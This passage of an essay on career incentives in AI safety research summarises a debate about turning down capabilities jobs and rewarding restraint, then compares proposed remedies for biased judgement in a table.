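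Some people resist the incentives, but Kulveit thinks that fear of catastrophe has typically taken control of them and silenced every other desire. He calls this an internal dictatorship and compares such people to those who avoid sex for fear of burning in hell. He considers it unhealthy and a poor state of mind for conceptual research. He says he knows perhaps tens of people who can sensibly weigh the danger against their other motives. For everyone else, he guesses that changing the incentives would be better than relying on self-sacrifice.

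John Wentworth replied that Kulveit's points were true but left out the obvious feeling. Wentworth could very likely earn ten times his income by working on capabilities, but he would much rather not die. He thinks anyone who remembers this will immediately see that speeding up AI for a few million dollars is a terrible bargain. He accepts that the obvious answer is sometimes wrong, but if someone considers a capabilities job and feels none of this, he suspects that they are looking for an excuse to take it.

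Wentworth agreed that Kulveit's psychological claims seemed to describe most people. But he said that, contrary to what Kulveit had supposed, he doesn't bring the danger into a negotiation with his other motives. Whenever he feels the pull of conventional status, something in his head screams "IT'S A TRAP!" He believes that following this pull mostly makes people conform, and in the long run gives them less power and status than it seemed to promise. Recognizing the trap feels to him like a teachable skill, though in practice people seem to have to learn it the hard way. Another commenter noted that the trap also comes with a lot of money, which can make everyday life much nicer.

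Ngo agreed with most of Kulveit's claims but said he wasn't trying to change most people. He is writing for those who are close to being able to do what Wentworth describes, and hopes that a few leaders who do it very well will make it easier for others. He expects groups that give credit for steps not taken, or for job offers turned down, to be far more effective in the long term. He accepts that such a group may have to stay small and exclude people who can't sustain the sacrifice. The early community around LessWrong was also small, and its influence grew quickly.

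He conceded that the wider community has taken little notice of Ben Hoffman, who made many of Ngo's points years earlier, and that this is one piece of evidence for Kulveit's side.

Some people give up money without feeling that they are making a sacrifice. One commenter, who had quit a job to help lead PauseAI Germany, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, had hardly any money left but thought that friends with well-paid jobs were the ones making the sacrifice. The commenter had developed this attitude through meditation and similar practices, and expected that most people would need at least four years to do the same. If that is right, a community can't rely on newcomers having this attitude when it sets rules for them.

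### Paying people for what they didn't do

Kulveit and Ngo disagree less than they seem to, because a group that admires people for turning down jobs has already changed its incentives. This is hard to do for more than a few friends. Another commenter pointed out that anyone can claim not to have done something, and Kulveit agreed that it is hard to assign credit for this.

One reader suggested that researchers who withhold a dangerous idea could post a hash of it, which is a short code that a computer calculates from a text. The hash reveals nothing about the text, but it lets the author prove later that the text existed when the hash was posted. Once someone else had published the idea, the first researcher could reveal her version and claim credit for having withheld it. Another commenter had considered this and decided against it, because showing that the idea was good would take a lot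 of writing and perhaps experiments. Someone could also post hashes of a hundred half-formed guesses and later reveal only the three that came true.

Penalising harm may be easier than rewarding restraint. The commenter who doubted claims of restraint also proposed penalising harm, comparing it to a tax on pollution, and hoped someone would quantify how much various actions had sped up the race. But Christiano and Habryka couldn't agree on whether ChatGPT had brought powerful AI one week closer or sixteen, so any such penalty would be hard to set.

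A job offer is easier to verify than a withheld idea because there is usually a letter. A funder could give some preference to applicants who turned down an offer and wrote out their reasons at the time. Some people would apply for jobs just to turn them down, but that takes a lot of effort, and not every applicant gets an offer.

### Which remedy for which problem

| Proposal | Main cost | What it acts on | Evidence |
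|---|---|---|---|
| Listing weaknesses, considering the opposite | An hour or so | Beliefs and arguments | A few experiments, some of them small |
| Judging before learning the incentive | Weeks of reading before applying | Beliefs | Several experiments, some of them large |
| Disclosing conflicts | Very little | Shared knowledge | Mixed, and it can backfire |
| Savings and a line of retreat | A cheaper life | Beliefs | No direct tests |
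| An unrelated job | Most of the working week | Beliefs and selection | None |
| Long grants for newcomers | More money per person | Selection | Arithmetic only |
| Public cruxes and retrospectives | Embarrassment, perhaps trouble at work | Arguments and shared knowledge | A few examples |
| Giving up money and prestige | Large, and hard to keep up | Beliefs and shared knowledge | Anecdotes on both sides |
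| Credit for restraint | Checking people's claims | Selection and beliefs | None |

The remedies with the best evidence act on one person's judgement over an hour or two, and would do little about selection. Inés could honestly list every weakness of her tests and still believe in them, and the company would still have hired her partly for that belief. A funder who worries that everyone in the field agrees should therefore fund long grants before workshops about bias. Karl, who can't change how funders behave, should start with the list because it takes only an hour.

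A training programme could test with fairly little effort whether the laboratory results apply to AI safety careers. It could ask all its new researchers to rate the importance of a dozen topics, with half the researchers answering just before they learn which mentor has accepted them and half just after. If the second group rates their own mentors' topics higher than the first group does, the placement has probably changed their judgement. The programme could ask everyone again a year later to see whether the people who recorded their opinions before learning their placement had drifted less.
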